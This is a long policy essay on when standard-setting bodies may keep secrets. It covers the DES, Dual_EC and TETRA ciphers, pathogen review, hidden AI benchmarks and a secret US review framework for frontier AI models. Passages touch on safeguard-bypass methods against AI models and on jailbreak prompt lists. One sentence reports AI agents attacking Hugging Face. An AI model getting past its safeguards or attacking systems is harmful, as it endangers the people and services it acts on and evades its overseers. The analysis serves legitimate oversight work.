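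Other secrets become more dangerous when open models catch up. A list of prompts that draw out useful help with a weapon is of little value to an attacker while every capable model has good safeguards, but of more value once the attacker can run a capable model with the safeguards removed. Open models may also lag by a different amount in biology than in general ability, because some developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data. The lag is better used to decide how often the panel should check its assumptions. If open models can catch up in three months, the panel shouldn't wait a year between checks.

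### When waiting doesn't help

Some knowledge stays dangerous for so long that a release date is meaningless. The threat description in the earlier example had an H five times as large as v. If its harm halved every 20 years, the formula would give a wait of about 46 years, and nobody should take a thirty-person verifier's promise to disclose it in the 2070s seriously. The US government has the same problem with its archives. A 2009 executive order automatically declassifies most secret records after 25 years, but it lets agencies keep the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction secret even after 50 years.

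For such material, the panel should set a date for a new review rather than for release. Someone who had no part in the original decision should check whether the passage is still dangerous and whether a fuller summary has become safe. The panel should publish the result of each review, even if nothing has changed.

The formula can also give a date that is too late to be useful. It treats v as constant, but scrutiny of a standard is worth less as the standard gets old. If v halves every S months, the release date becomes:

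t = log₂(H/v) ÷ (1/T − 1/S)

If the harm from disclosure starts at 8 times the value of scrutiny (H/v = 8) and halves every 4 months (T), the wait is 12 months when the value of scrutiny stays constant and 18 when it halves every 12 months (S). With an 18-month wait, a verifier that replaces its standard every year would publish the reasons for the first version six months after the second took effect. If S is no longer than T, the formula never gives a release date, because the value of scrutiny falls at least as fast as the harm.

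A panel that followed the formula strictly could therefore avoid scrutiny by revising its standard often. To prevent this, the panel should release the reasons for the old version before it takes comments on the new one, so that critics can use them. If some passages are still too dangerous to release, the cleared reviewers should reread them and say publicly whether the new version repeats any mistake they can see. Old reasons are also worth more than the formula suggests when a panel keeps its old pass mark in the new version, or when people still use models that passed the old test.

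### A schedule for the invented panel

The panel could publish the following schedule with its standard. The periods are illustrative and run from the standard's starting date unless the table gives a different start.

| Material | Release it when | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless test questions | The verifier retires the test | 24 months |
| Names of models with bad results | The developer fixes or withdraws the model | 90 days after the developer learns the result |
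| Safeguard settings | The developer replaces them | Review at 12 months |
| Trade secrets about an unreleased model | The developer releases the model | Review at 12 months |
| Record of the private discussion of the pass mark | The date arrives | One month before comments open on the next version |
| Laboratory steps and dangerous questions | A review finds that publication would add almost no harm | None; review every year |

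Names and scores are published after 90 days even if the developer has done nothing, but the method of getting past its safeguards stays secret, because a published attack on an AI model may keep working for much longer than 90 days. This makes the arrangement closer to the PCAOB's threat than to Project Zero's practice.

Release should happen automatically on the set date. Anyone who wants to postpone it should have to apply in writing before then, and somebody who didn't ask for the secrecy should decide. The panel should publish each extension, with the reason for it and the new date. It should also leave a sealed copy of the material, with instructions for releasing it, with the government department that relies on the standard. A verifier with thirty staff could easily close before the release date.

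## Finding the errors and favours that secrecy hides

Setting a date for releasing secret records lets outsiders judge a decision, but only years after it took effect. People who rely on a standard want to notice mistakes sooner, while most of the evidence is still secret. They can learn what to look for from cryptography, where standards have combined public rules with secret reasons since the 1970s and many of the secrets have since come out.

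### Two sets of unexplained numbers

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM submitted one, and in 1977 the bureau adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Anyone could read the whole cipher, including eight tables of numbers, called S-boxes, that scramble the message. But IBM wouldn't fully explain how it had chosen the numbers. It said the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked it to keep some test findings private. Critics suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use.

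The numbers were a defence, as one of IBM's designers explained in 1994 (Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*). By 1974 the team knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. An S-box helps the attacker if a given difference in its input usually produces one particular difference in its output. IBM let any such match occur for at most 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference, so each S-box on the attacker's path multiplies a pattern's chance of surviving by at most a quarter. A pattern has to pass through roughly 19 S-boxes in twelve rounds of scrambling. If the boxes act independently, its chance of surviving is at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion.

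Outsiders didn't publish the attack, called differential cryptanalysis, until about 1990. Biham and Shamir added a late note to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* reporting that IBM's team had kept it secret for 18 years. Biham and Shamir's attack on DES was impractical because it needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

IBM therefore had a good reason for secrecy, since explaining the tables would have taught other countries a powerful way to break ciphers. But the secrecy also kept designers elsewhere from learning what to defend against. Between 1988 and 1990, cryptographers used the same ideas to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. That was bad for FEAL's users, though American officials may have counted it as a benefit.

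The real weakness of DES was its key length, which was public. The key was only 56 bits long, which gives about 72 quadrillion possible keys, while IBM's earlier cipher had used 128 bits. At a public workshop in 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key within a day. The warning was broadly right. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

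Who shortened the key is still unclear. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) of a classified inquiry found that NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, but that IBM made the decision and NSA did not tamper with the design. Nothing that has come out since contradicts the finding about tampering, but the public had only a few pages of conclusions, so a sceptic in 1978 had little reason to believe it. Decades later, one expert reviewing NIST's work saw no technical justification for shortening the key, while another thought a short key had made the hardware of the time easier to build. NIST had no written record of the decision.

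The second set of numbers belonged to Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST standardised in 2006. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. NSA designed the method, but no document published at the time named NSA as the designer, according to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015).

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of mathematical structure in which a point can be multiplied by a number. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It produces its output from *s*Q and its next secret number from *s*P. Working back from *s*Q to *s* is practically impossible. But suppose whoever picked the points made sure that P = *d*Q, and kept *d*. That person can multiply an output by *d*:

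*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The result is the generator's next secret number, which lets the attacker calculate all later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but the attacker can recover them by trying at most 65,536 possibilities. Bernstein and others tested the attack on commercial software by substituting points for which they knew *d*. The attack on one product from the company RSA took a small cluster of computers under three seconds.

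Insiders had plenty of warning. In 2004 NIST's John Kelsey asked where Q came from. A colleague on the project replied that there was a safer way to generate it, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and had told him not to discuss it publicly. By January 2005 two other participants in the standards work had discovered the back door and applied for a patent covering ways to use or avoid it. In 2006 academics showed that the method's output wasn't properly random. The obvious fix was to produce fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the back door, but NIST published the method without this change.

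The public learned of the possible back door in August 2007, when two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described it at a conference. NIST told the security writer Bruce Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept Dual_EC in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and later removed it. Nobody has published *d*, so there is no direct proof that NSA kept it, but Edward Felten, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for NIST, thought a deliberate trap door was highly likely.

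From outside, the two cases looked much the same. In both cases, the NSA had been involved with numbers that nobody would explain, and a government body vouched for the result. Someone who trusted the government would have been right about the DES tables and almost certainly wrong about Dual_EC, while a sceptic would have wrongly suspected the DES tables.

A more useful question would have been whether the standard-setter could remove the doubt without revealing a legitimate secret. IBM couldn't easily do so, because properly explaining the tables would have revealed the attack. NIST could have generated new points at a public ceremony, as Felten later suggested, without disclosing anything of NSA's. Instead it let users generate their own points but recommended against it, and certified only products that used NSA's. NSA argued that existing devices already used its points, but NIST could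 have allowed them for those devices and recommended new ones to everyone else. A body that turns down such an easy way to clear itself deserves more suspicion than one that only keeps a secret.

### A cipher that customers couldn't read

TETRA is a radio standard that police, ambulance services and operators of power grids and railways use in more than a hundred countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published it in 1995 but kept its encryption ciphers secret and gave them to manufacturers under confidentiality agreements. As with DES, outsiders did not know the reasons behind the design, but this time they could not test the ciphers either.

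Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue bought a radio and extracted its ciphers. *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023) showed that one of them, TEA1, secretly reduced its advertised 80-bit key to 32 bits. An ordinary computer can try all of the about 4 billion possible 32-bit keys in minutes. There are 281 trillion times as many 80-bit keys. ETSI objected to the term "back door" and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength.

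Export controls may well explain the weak cipher, but they don't justify advertising an 80-bit key. Customers knew that the cipher was secret, which made it a shallow secret in Pozen's terms. The shortened key was a much deeper secret, because buyers had no reason to ask about it. Announcing it would have shown eavesdroppers which radios to attack, but it would also have warned police forces not to buy them.

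There were two earlier signs. ETSI advertised four ciphers as having 80-bit keys but set different rules about who could have them, and TEA1 was the one for wide export. A customer could have asked why a government would restrict one of these ciphers and freely export another. The journalist Kim Zetter also pointed to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 in which a company hoping to sell TETRA radios to Iran described the encryption as less than 40 bits, so some people in the industry evidently knew it was weaker than advertised.

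ETSI decided later in 2023 to publish its ciphers, including new ones meant to replace the old. This did not cover the second layer of encryption that some users add, which an industry association designed and also kept secret. ETSI had recommended such a layer as protection against the flaws found in 2023. In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported that one version of it cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits, the length that had proved too short for DES. When a body responds to a flaw by recommending another secret component, someone independent should examine that component first.

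### What NIST changed

NIST had already shown that it could set a cipher standard in the open. In 1997 it announced a competition to replace DES. Cryptographers from around the world submitted 15 designs with explanations, then spent about two years trying to break each other's entries. Because they were competing, the people best able to find a flaw had a strong reason to publish it. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000 and published its reasons. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), based on that design, took effect in 2002, and governments and companies still rely on it.

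Only four years later the same agency standardised Dual_EC. The generator had begun in an industry committee, and outsiders generally had to pay to see the committee's drafts. NIST took over much of the text without fully checking it, and had no elliptic curve expert on staff. In one internal draft, Kelsey asked for help from someone who understood the attacks, because he was "really blowing smoke here". A reputation for openness earned on one standard is therefore weak evidence of how openly the next will be set.

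After the 2013 leaks, NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to examine its methods. The committee appointed seven outside experts, whose assessments appear in its report *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). NIST's own staff gave the experts the best diagnosis of the failure. The staff had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when they should have asked whether to include a method that could have one. The second question is mathematical and had a clear answer in 2006, whereas the first tends to make people judge the character of a colleague at NSA.

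The law on advisory committees didn't allow the experts to write a joint report. This turned out to be useful, because readers can see where they differed. Vint Cerf of Google thought NIST's staff were probably too hard on themselves. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called NIST negligent and said there wasn't enough information to tell whether it had been complicit. The experts had only one full-day meeting. NSA, the agency under most suspicion, also controlled some of the evidence, since it had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the experts could read it.

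The committee recommended more in-house expertise, better records, open competitions where appropriate, and the freedom to reject NSA's advice. NIST told the reviewers that it would now require standards to acknowledge NSA's contributions. After two rounds of public comment, NIST (2016) issued NISTIR 7977, which describes how it will develop cryptographic standards. In it, NIST promises to be open about where a design came from, to publish every draft for comment, and not to knowingly conceal security properties.

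That promise covers only what NIST does "knowingly", and there is no good evidence that its staff knew of a trap door in Dual_EC, because they trusted somebody else. NIST has also committed to make every effort to ensure that other organisations' contributions don't compromise security, and this commitment is more relevant to that failure. For an AI standard, it means that somebody without ties to a developer should check any test, threshold or safeguard the developer contributes, even if the engineer who wrote it is well liked.

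Open competition won't work for some parts of an AI standard. The competition that produced AES took almost five years, and a public contest can't use secret questions about weapons. A verifier could still publish how it scores answers and invite rival verifiers to find models that pass the test but shouldn't.

### Reviewing dangerous pathogens in private

Cryptographers can eventually analyse a secret cipher and show that it is weak. A secret decision about risk is harder to check, even years later, because outsiders may have only the decision to examine.

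In December 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework, usually called P3CO, for reviewing proposed research expected to create more dangerous versions of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The funding agency, in most cases the National Institutes of Health, referred such proposals to a departmental group, which weighed the risks and benefits and advised on whether to fund the work. The criteria were public, but the department didn't name the group's members or publish its reviews.

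In February 2019 the magazine *Science* revealed that the department had approved new experiments by the two groups whose bird flu papers had caused the earlier publication dispute. The department said it couldn't release the reviews because they contained proprietary information and details that might affect competition for grants. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, two public-health researchers, objected in the *Washington Post* that the public would bear the risk of a pandemic and deserved to know who had approved the work and why.

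The department's reason for secrecy could justify removing some passages from a review, but it doesn't explain why the public couldn't know what kinds of expert took part or why they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The approvals may have been sensible. But because the reasons weren't public, critics could only object to the idea of the experiments, and the department got no credit for any precautions the reviewers had required.

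Even without access to any review, outsiders could see that by early 2023 the department had examined only three projects in about five years. Either scientists were proposing very little of this work or the funding agencies were referring very little of it. GAO reported in January 2023 that the framework gave agencies no standard for judging when research was "reasonably anticipated" to create such a pathogen, so they could interpret the phrase differently. It recommended that the department write a standard and share non-sensitive information about how the reviews worked and what expertise the reviewers had. Two months later the government's biosecurity advisory board, which had reviewed the bird flu papers, called for a broader definition of the research covered and more openness about decisions.

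Keeping individual decisions secret hardly ever requires hiding how many there were, so a low number of cases is useful evidence. An AI verifier can publish how many models it tested, how many crossed the threshold and how many exceptions it granted. If it has tested forty models and never found one that needs the full safeguards, outsiders can ask whether the models are weak or the test misses strong ones.

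In May 2024 the White House science office issued a broader policy to replace P3CO. On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy took effect, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, until a new policy was ready. He also asked for a way to report such research publicly. He gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but it missed the deadline. Critics of P3CO had wanted reviewers to explain their decisions, but the government largely stopped the work for a time. Secrecy may have contributed to the halt by leaving the framework with few defenders outside the department, though the argument over the origins of Covid-19 probably mattered more.

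### One secret test and one public test

AI developers have recently relied on two well-known tests that differ in secrecy, and both turned out to have serious faults.

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 and kept nearly all of them secret so that developers couldn't train on them. The next month OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. That day Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier, that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen. Some of the mathematicians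 who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But the secrecy was supposed to keep them from developers, and OpenAI had them. None of the four grounds for secrecy justifies withholding a funder's name, and disclosing it wouldn't have revealed any of the problems. For the first month, anyone comparing o3 with its rivals would have wrongly assumed that every developer had equal access to the problems.

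The problems also had mistakes. At launch, Epoch estimated from a second reviewer's checks that about one in 20 needed correcting. In June 2026, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems.

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 real faults from open software projects. A model has to repair each fault, and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software developers had screened out tasks that seemed unfair. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. It had also audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole set.

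The figures of 42 and 16 per cent don't establish that secrecy more than doubles the number of errors. OpenAI audited only the tasks that models often failed, so there may be more faults in the rest, and the two organisations counted different kinds of mistake. Also, far fewer people can check research-level mathematics than a software repair. Publishing SWE-bench exposed it to training, and its faults still remained for a year and a half. Secrecy can keep models from learning a test, provided the people running it don't give it to a developer, but somebody still has to check the answers.

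Checking ten randomly chosen problems would have found errors on FrontierMath's scale. If 42 per cent of problems are wrong, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4 per cent. Even a checker who notices only half of the errors has a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one. The method is much weaker when errors are rare. If 5 per cent of problems are wrong, a checker who notices every error has only a 40 per cent chance of finding any.

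In the invented case, the specialist in exam design should choose the sample, because the verifier's staff might pick the questions they think are best. The verifier could then publish how many questions were checked and how many were wrong without revealing any of them.

### Warning signs

None of the signs below proves that a standard is bad. The DES tables, for example, were sound, but they would have shown the third sign because the NSA advised on them. Each sign is a reason to ask the standards body for something specific. If the body could safely provide it but refuses, that refusal gives outsiders a stronger reason for concern than the sign itself.

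| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The body won't explain a number, although it could safely choose a new one in public | Dual_EC's two points | A new number, chosen in front of witnesses |
| The public documents don't say who designed a part of the standard or who reviewed a decision | NSA's role in Dual_EC; the P3CO reviewers | Names, or at least employers, expertise and interests |
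| An adviser would benefit from a weakness | NSA, in all its work on NIST's ciphers | A check by someone who would lose from the weakness |
| The body answers "could this be abused?" with "we have no evidence that anyone has" | NIST's reply about Dual_EC in 2007 | A change that makes the abuse impossible |
| A specific technical objection gets no published answer | The 2006 papers on Dual_EC's biased output | A written reply before the standard takes effect |
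| The rules make the safer option harder to use | Certification only for products with NSA's points | Equal treatment for the safer option |
| Products with the same stated strength have different restrictions on sale | TETRA's four ciphers | The tested strength of each |
| Nobody can say why a requirement became weaker | The DES key; the weapons removed from the nuclear plants' design basis threat | A dated record of who proposed the change and why |
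| Very few cases reach the reviewers | P3CO's three projects | The number considered and the rule for referring them |
| A funder has access to a test that its competitors can't see | OpenAI and FrontierMath | The funding and access terms, published before any scores |
| Nobody independent has checked a random sample of the answers | FrontierMath's corrections | The size of the sample and the number of errors |
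| Many models fail the same questions | SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests | A check of those questions before anyone blames the models |

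## Two processes judged: the unpublished federal framework and California's law

In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before their release, and told companies that the framework wouldn't be published. California was meanwhile setting up a system of private verifiers under a published law. The comparison is a little unfair to the White House, because its framework seems to be in use already, whereas most of California's standards don't exist yet, so the state has little to keep secret.

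### The federal framework

President Trump ordered the framework on June 2 in Executive Order 14409. Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing to see the text, sets out the order's main terms in its *Complaint* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmark for determining whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. A developer would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model, and selected "trusted partners" could use it before its general release. The order requires the benchmark, but not the framework, to be classified. The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

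Most other details come from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". Open models are exempt, although a day later The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were thinking of including them. According to press reports collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the model would spend the 30 days in a high-security environment that logs all access. Even the company's own employees would have limited use of it, and officials from several parts of the administration would review it.

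The order, as quoted by Fortune (2026), says the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing" requirement. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended access to two of its models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Developers will probably remember this when deciding whether to volunteer their next models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, Fuller's objection to the king's secret code applies to the framework too.

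### Reasons for and against publishing it

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it, saying officials weren't going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The next day, White House staff went through the text with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Daily Signal, the administration's defenders have cited national security and said the document was still changing. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that the White House also argued that some of the tests could contain classified information.

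National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark. A low score would let a developer avoid a month's delay, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. Some questions about hacking might also help attackers if published. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of the secrecy, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works."

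The second defence is weak, because many public documents change and readers can identify the one they have by its version number. If the framework was settled enough to show to companies, it could also have been published as a draft.

A columnist at Semafor is more sympathetic, arguing that the government isn't hiding anything because "there isn’t a ball to hide yet". The columnist compares AI to air travel in the 1920s, which was dangerous and took decades of accidents, research and regulation to make safe. Nobody can yet certify that an AI model is safe. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government an early look at new models, which could help it attack and defend computer systems, and the government would want to keep that private anyway.

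This may well explain the secrecy, but it is a much stronger reason to hide what the government learns from a model than to hide the rules for obtaining one. It also raises a concern familiar from Dual_EC. A model good at finding software flaws is valuable to an agency that breaks into foreign systems, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered. Outsiders can't tell whether reviewers must report the flaws they find to software makers or may keep some for spying.

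Secrecy could also undermine a voluntary scheme. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that weren't at the August meeting may not submit their models because they know too little about the process. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which trusted partners will get models early, or whether they include foreign governments. A partner with early access might fix its own systems months before its competitors, so officials could do a friendly company a large favour by putting it on the list, though there is no public evidence that they have.

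Groups usually allied with each party oppose the secrecy. The Center for American Progress, on the left, and Americans for Prosperity, on the right, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The letter argues that public discussion would help the United States keep its lead over China, and that secrecy will probably reduce public trust in the government. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups support the letter.

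Protect Democracy's most practical argument is that secrecy about the federal review makes independent testers' work harder. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts within about six weeks. But independent testers still can't find out whether the federal review looks for the same kind of failure, so they may duplicate its work or miss something they assume it covers.

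The Commerce Department's small AI testing centre used to publish its test results for AI models. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asked about reports that somebody had told the centre to stop. By November the centre had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials also told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change hope it will bring the centre more money and attention, but the public can now see little of the federal rules or test results.

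### The records lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests to four agencies, asking for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds, so its requests are fairly hard to dismiss as reckless.

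The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order the agencies to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. The group argued that later disclosure would be much less useful because developers release new models every few weeks or months.

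By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the release revealed the framework only "very partly" and posted the first page as typical of the rest. The pages were evidently heavily redacted. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request in a joint report to the court. On October 30, ONCD told the group that the four agencies were withholding in full all 30 records that matched the narrower request.

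The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. The refusal may not have broken that agreement, because an agency can agree to search for records and still claim that the law exempts them from disclosure.

In such lawsuits, agencies produce a Vaughn index, which lists the records they withheld and their legal grounds for withholding them. Protect Democracy posted ONCD's index, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it.

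| Records | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index is the first official confirmation of the framework's title and length. It also shows that the government was approving trusted partners five weeks before it finished the framework. Whoever chose the first partners either followed earlier rules or devised new ones while choosing.

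Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

### Do the exemptions fit?

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified under an executive order to protect national defence or foreign policy. In its letter, ONCD says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Judges can check whether a document was properly classified, but they usually defer to officials on the likely harm.

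The claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps the official spoke imprecisely, only parts of the framework were unclassified, or someone classified it later. The 2009 executive order on classification allows that even after a FOIA request, but only document by document and with a senior official's involvement. It also forbids classifying information to avoid embarrassment. ONCD could resolve most of the doubt, without giving an enemy useful information, by saying who classified the framework and when.

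Exemption 3 covers information that another law specifically protects. ONCD cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about attacks and defences, partly by keeping what they share out of FOIA releases. In a 2025 case summarised by the Department of Justice (2025), Exemptions 1 and 3 both depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods, because the agency relied on a different law, which protects intelligence sources and methods. The 2015 Act protects details such as a software flaw that a company has reported. Federal officials wrote the framework, so it is difficult to see how all seven pages could be information about threats that companies shared with them.

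Exemption 5 covers internal government communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit. ONCD claims privilege for officials' deliberations, lawyers' advice and presidential communications. These privileges fit the draft executive order well, since officials and lawyers should be able to argue about a draft without publishing every version. But the government also cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and it could state that authority in a sentence without releasing any advice.

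Allen (2026) goes further than the evidence in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writing on Protect Democracy's site that the process has no legal authority "of any kind". In its own complaint, Protect Democracy says only that the government hasn't identified a statute.

The privilege for deliberations is a poor fit for a finished framework. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court said an agency may withhold advice given before a decision but generally not the policies it then applies. The presidential privilege is ONCD's better argument because it can cover final documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework don't have executive privilege. In 2013, a judge on the court now hearing the case rejected the presidential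 privilege for an unclassified directive on foreign aid because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. The White House has shown the framework to several companies.

The government also relies on Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, to withhold the messages about trusted partners. It says it derived the names from customer lists that companies gave ONCD in confidence. After *Argus Leader*, this is a fairly strong claim, but it doesn't explain why ONCD can't publish the number of partners, how many are banks, hospitals or foreign governments, or the criteria for choosing them.

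Even when an exemption applies, an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the rest. ONCD says none of the 60 pages contains such a part. The executive order already made much of the framework's outline public, so it would be surprising if every sentence about who may apply and how long a review lasts were dangerous to release.

A judge who doubts the claim can read the seven pages in private. That would be a useful check, but the judge would decide only whether the law allows the secrecy. The framework could be lawfully secret and still have a poor benchmark, and nobody with access to it has a duty to tell the public.

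### California's law

California starts from a stronger position because an elected legislature passed SB 813 and published it. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for designating verifiers, and the working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from rival companies. In September, Executive Order N-9-26 brought the law's dates forward. The November report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* named its advisers, so readers can at least look up who employs them.

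The agency must publish its criteria for choosing verifiers, but these are not criteria for judging models. A Californian might be able to read exactly what qualifies a firm as a verifier without learning what score would make that firm call a model dangerous. The verifier's annual report may not include that score either, because it only has to summarise the firm's methods.

The agency may be able to solve this through its own designation criteria. It could require verifiers to publish their thresholds and pass marks but let them keep their test questions secret. A verifier that objects to these terms probably plans to hide more than its test questions.

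The working groups have the right kinds of knowledge. An engineer from one company is well placed to notice when a rival proposes a test on which the rival's own model does well. But the companies also share an interest in lenient standards that are cheap to meet, and rivalry gives their engineers no reason to object to those. The safety experts will have to object, as the insurer and the public-health official do on the invented panel.

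A single agreed report to the Legislature could hide which side gave way. GAO's investigators had this problem at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, even though they could read the secret drafts. The agency writing the report could reduce the problem by publishing who proposed each change, with dissents in the dissenters' own words. Likewise, a list of advisers' names doesn't show which of them wanted or opposed a particular recommendation.

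Bringing the dates forward will give people standards sooner, which matters when models change every few months. But drafting is usually hard to speed up, so an agency in a hurry is most likely to cut consultation short. The agency could guard against this by reserving a fixed month for outsiders to comment on each draft, and moving the final date if the draft is late.

An important limitation of California's approach is that private verifiers don't normally see classified intelligence about what foreign hackers can do or which systems they want to attack, so their tests may miss threats that a federal benchmark covers. Some of the federal secrecy is therefore useful, though outsiders can't tell how much.

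Keeping the federal framework unpublished also causes trouble for California. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (Becker, 2026), by a state senator whose district includes parts of Silicon Valley, supports Protect Democracy's request for a court order. Protect Democracy argues that California's legislators have had to work on AI standards without seeing the federal framework. A state verifier can't tell whether its threshold is stricter or looser than the federal one, and a developer might have to prepare the same model for two conflicting reviews.

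### The two processes side by side

The first six rows of the table list what a standard-setting body should always publish. "Secret" marks a question that outsiders can't answer because the government has withheld the evidence.

| Step | Federal framework | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and scope | Partly met: a lawsuit brought out the title, date and length, but only leaks describe the scope | Met: anyone can read the law |
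| Authority | Partly met: the executive order is public, but the government has named no statute behind the framework | Met: the Legislature passed the law and put a named agency in charge |
| Participants and funding | Not met: the government withholds the trusted partners' names. Secret: whether any company influenced the text | Partly met: the law says what kinds of people join the working groups, and the November report named its advisers. It is too early to judge verifiers' income |
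| Criteria that bind | Not met: the government withholds both the benchmark and the framework. Secret: whether the threshold is sensible | Partly met: the criteria for choosing verifiers must be public, but verifiers may only have to summarise their own tests |
| Grounds for each secret | Partly met: the index gives an exemption for each record, but it took a lawsuit, and some exemptions fit badly | Met on paper: verifiers must justify redactions as far as the need for secrecy allows |
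| A way to challenge it | Not met for the public: the lawsuit can challenge the secrecy but not the rules. Secret: whether developers can appeal | Partly met: critics can go to the Legislature, but that is a slow way to dispute one verifier's test |
| Meetings | Not met: officials met invited companies in private and published no account of what they said | Unsettled: the law doesn't say whether the working groups must meet in public |
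| Outside reviewers | Secret: the government has named none, and a judge would not assess the framework's quality | Partly met: safety experts help identify standards, but that differs from checking a verifier's hidden questions |
| Redaction | Not met: the government withheld all 60 pages and offered no summary of the rules | Partly met: verifiers must describe what they remove, but officials may get the redacted copy |
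| Release dates | Not met: the government has announced none | Not met: verifiers must keep the originals for five years, with no date for releasing them |

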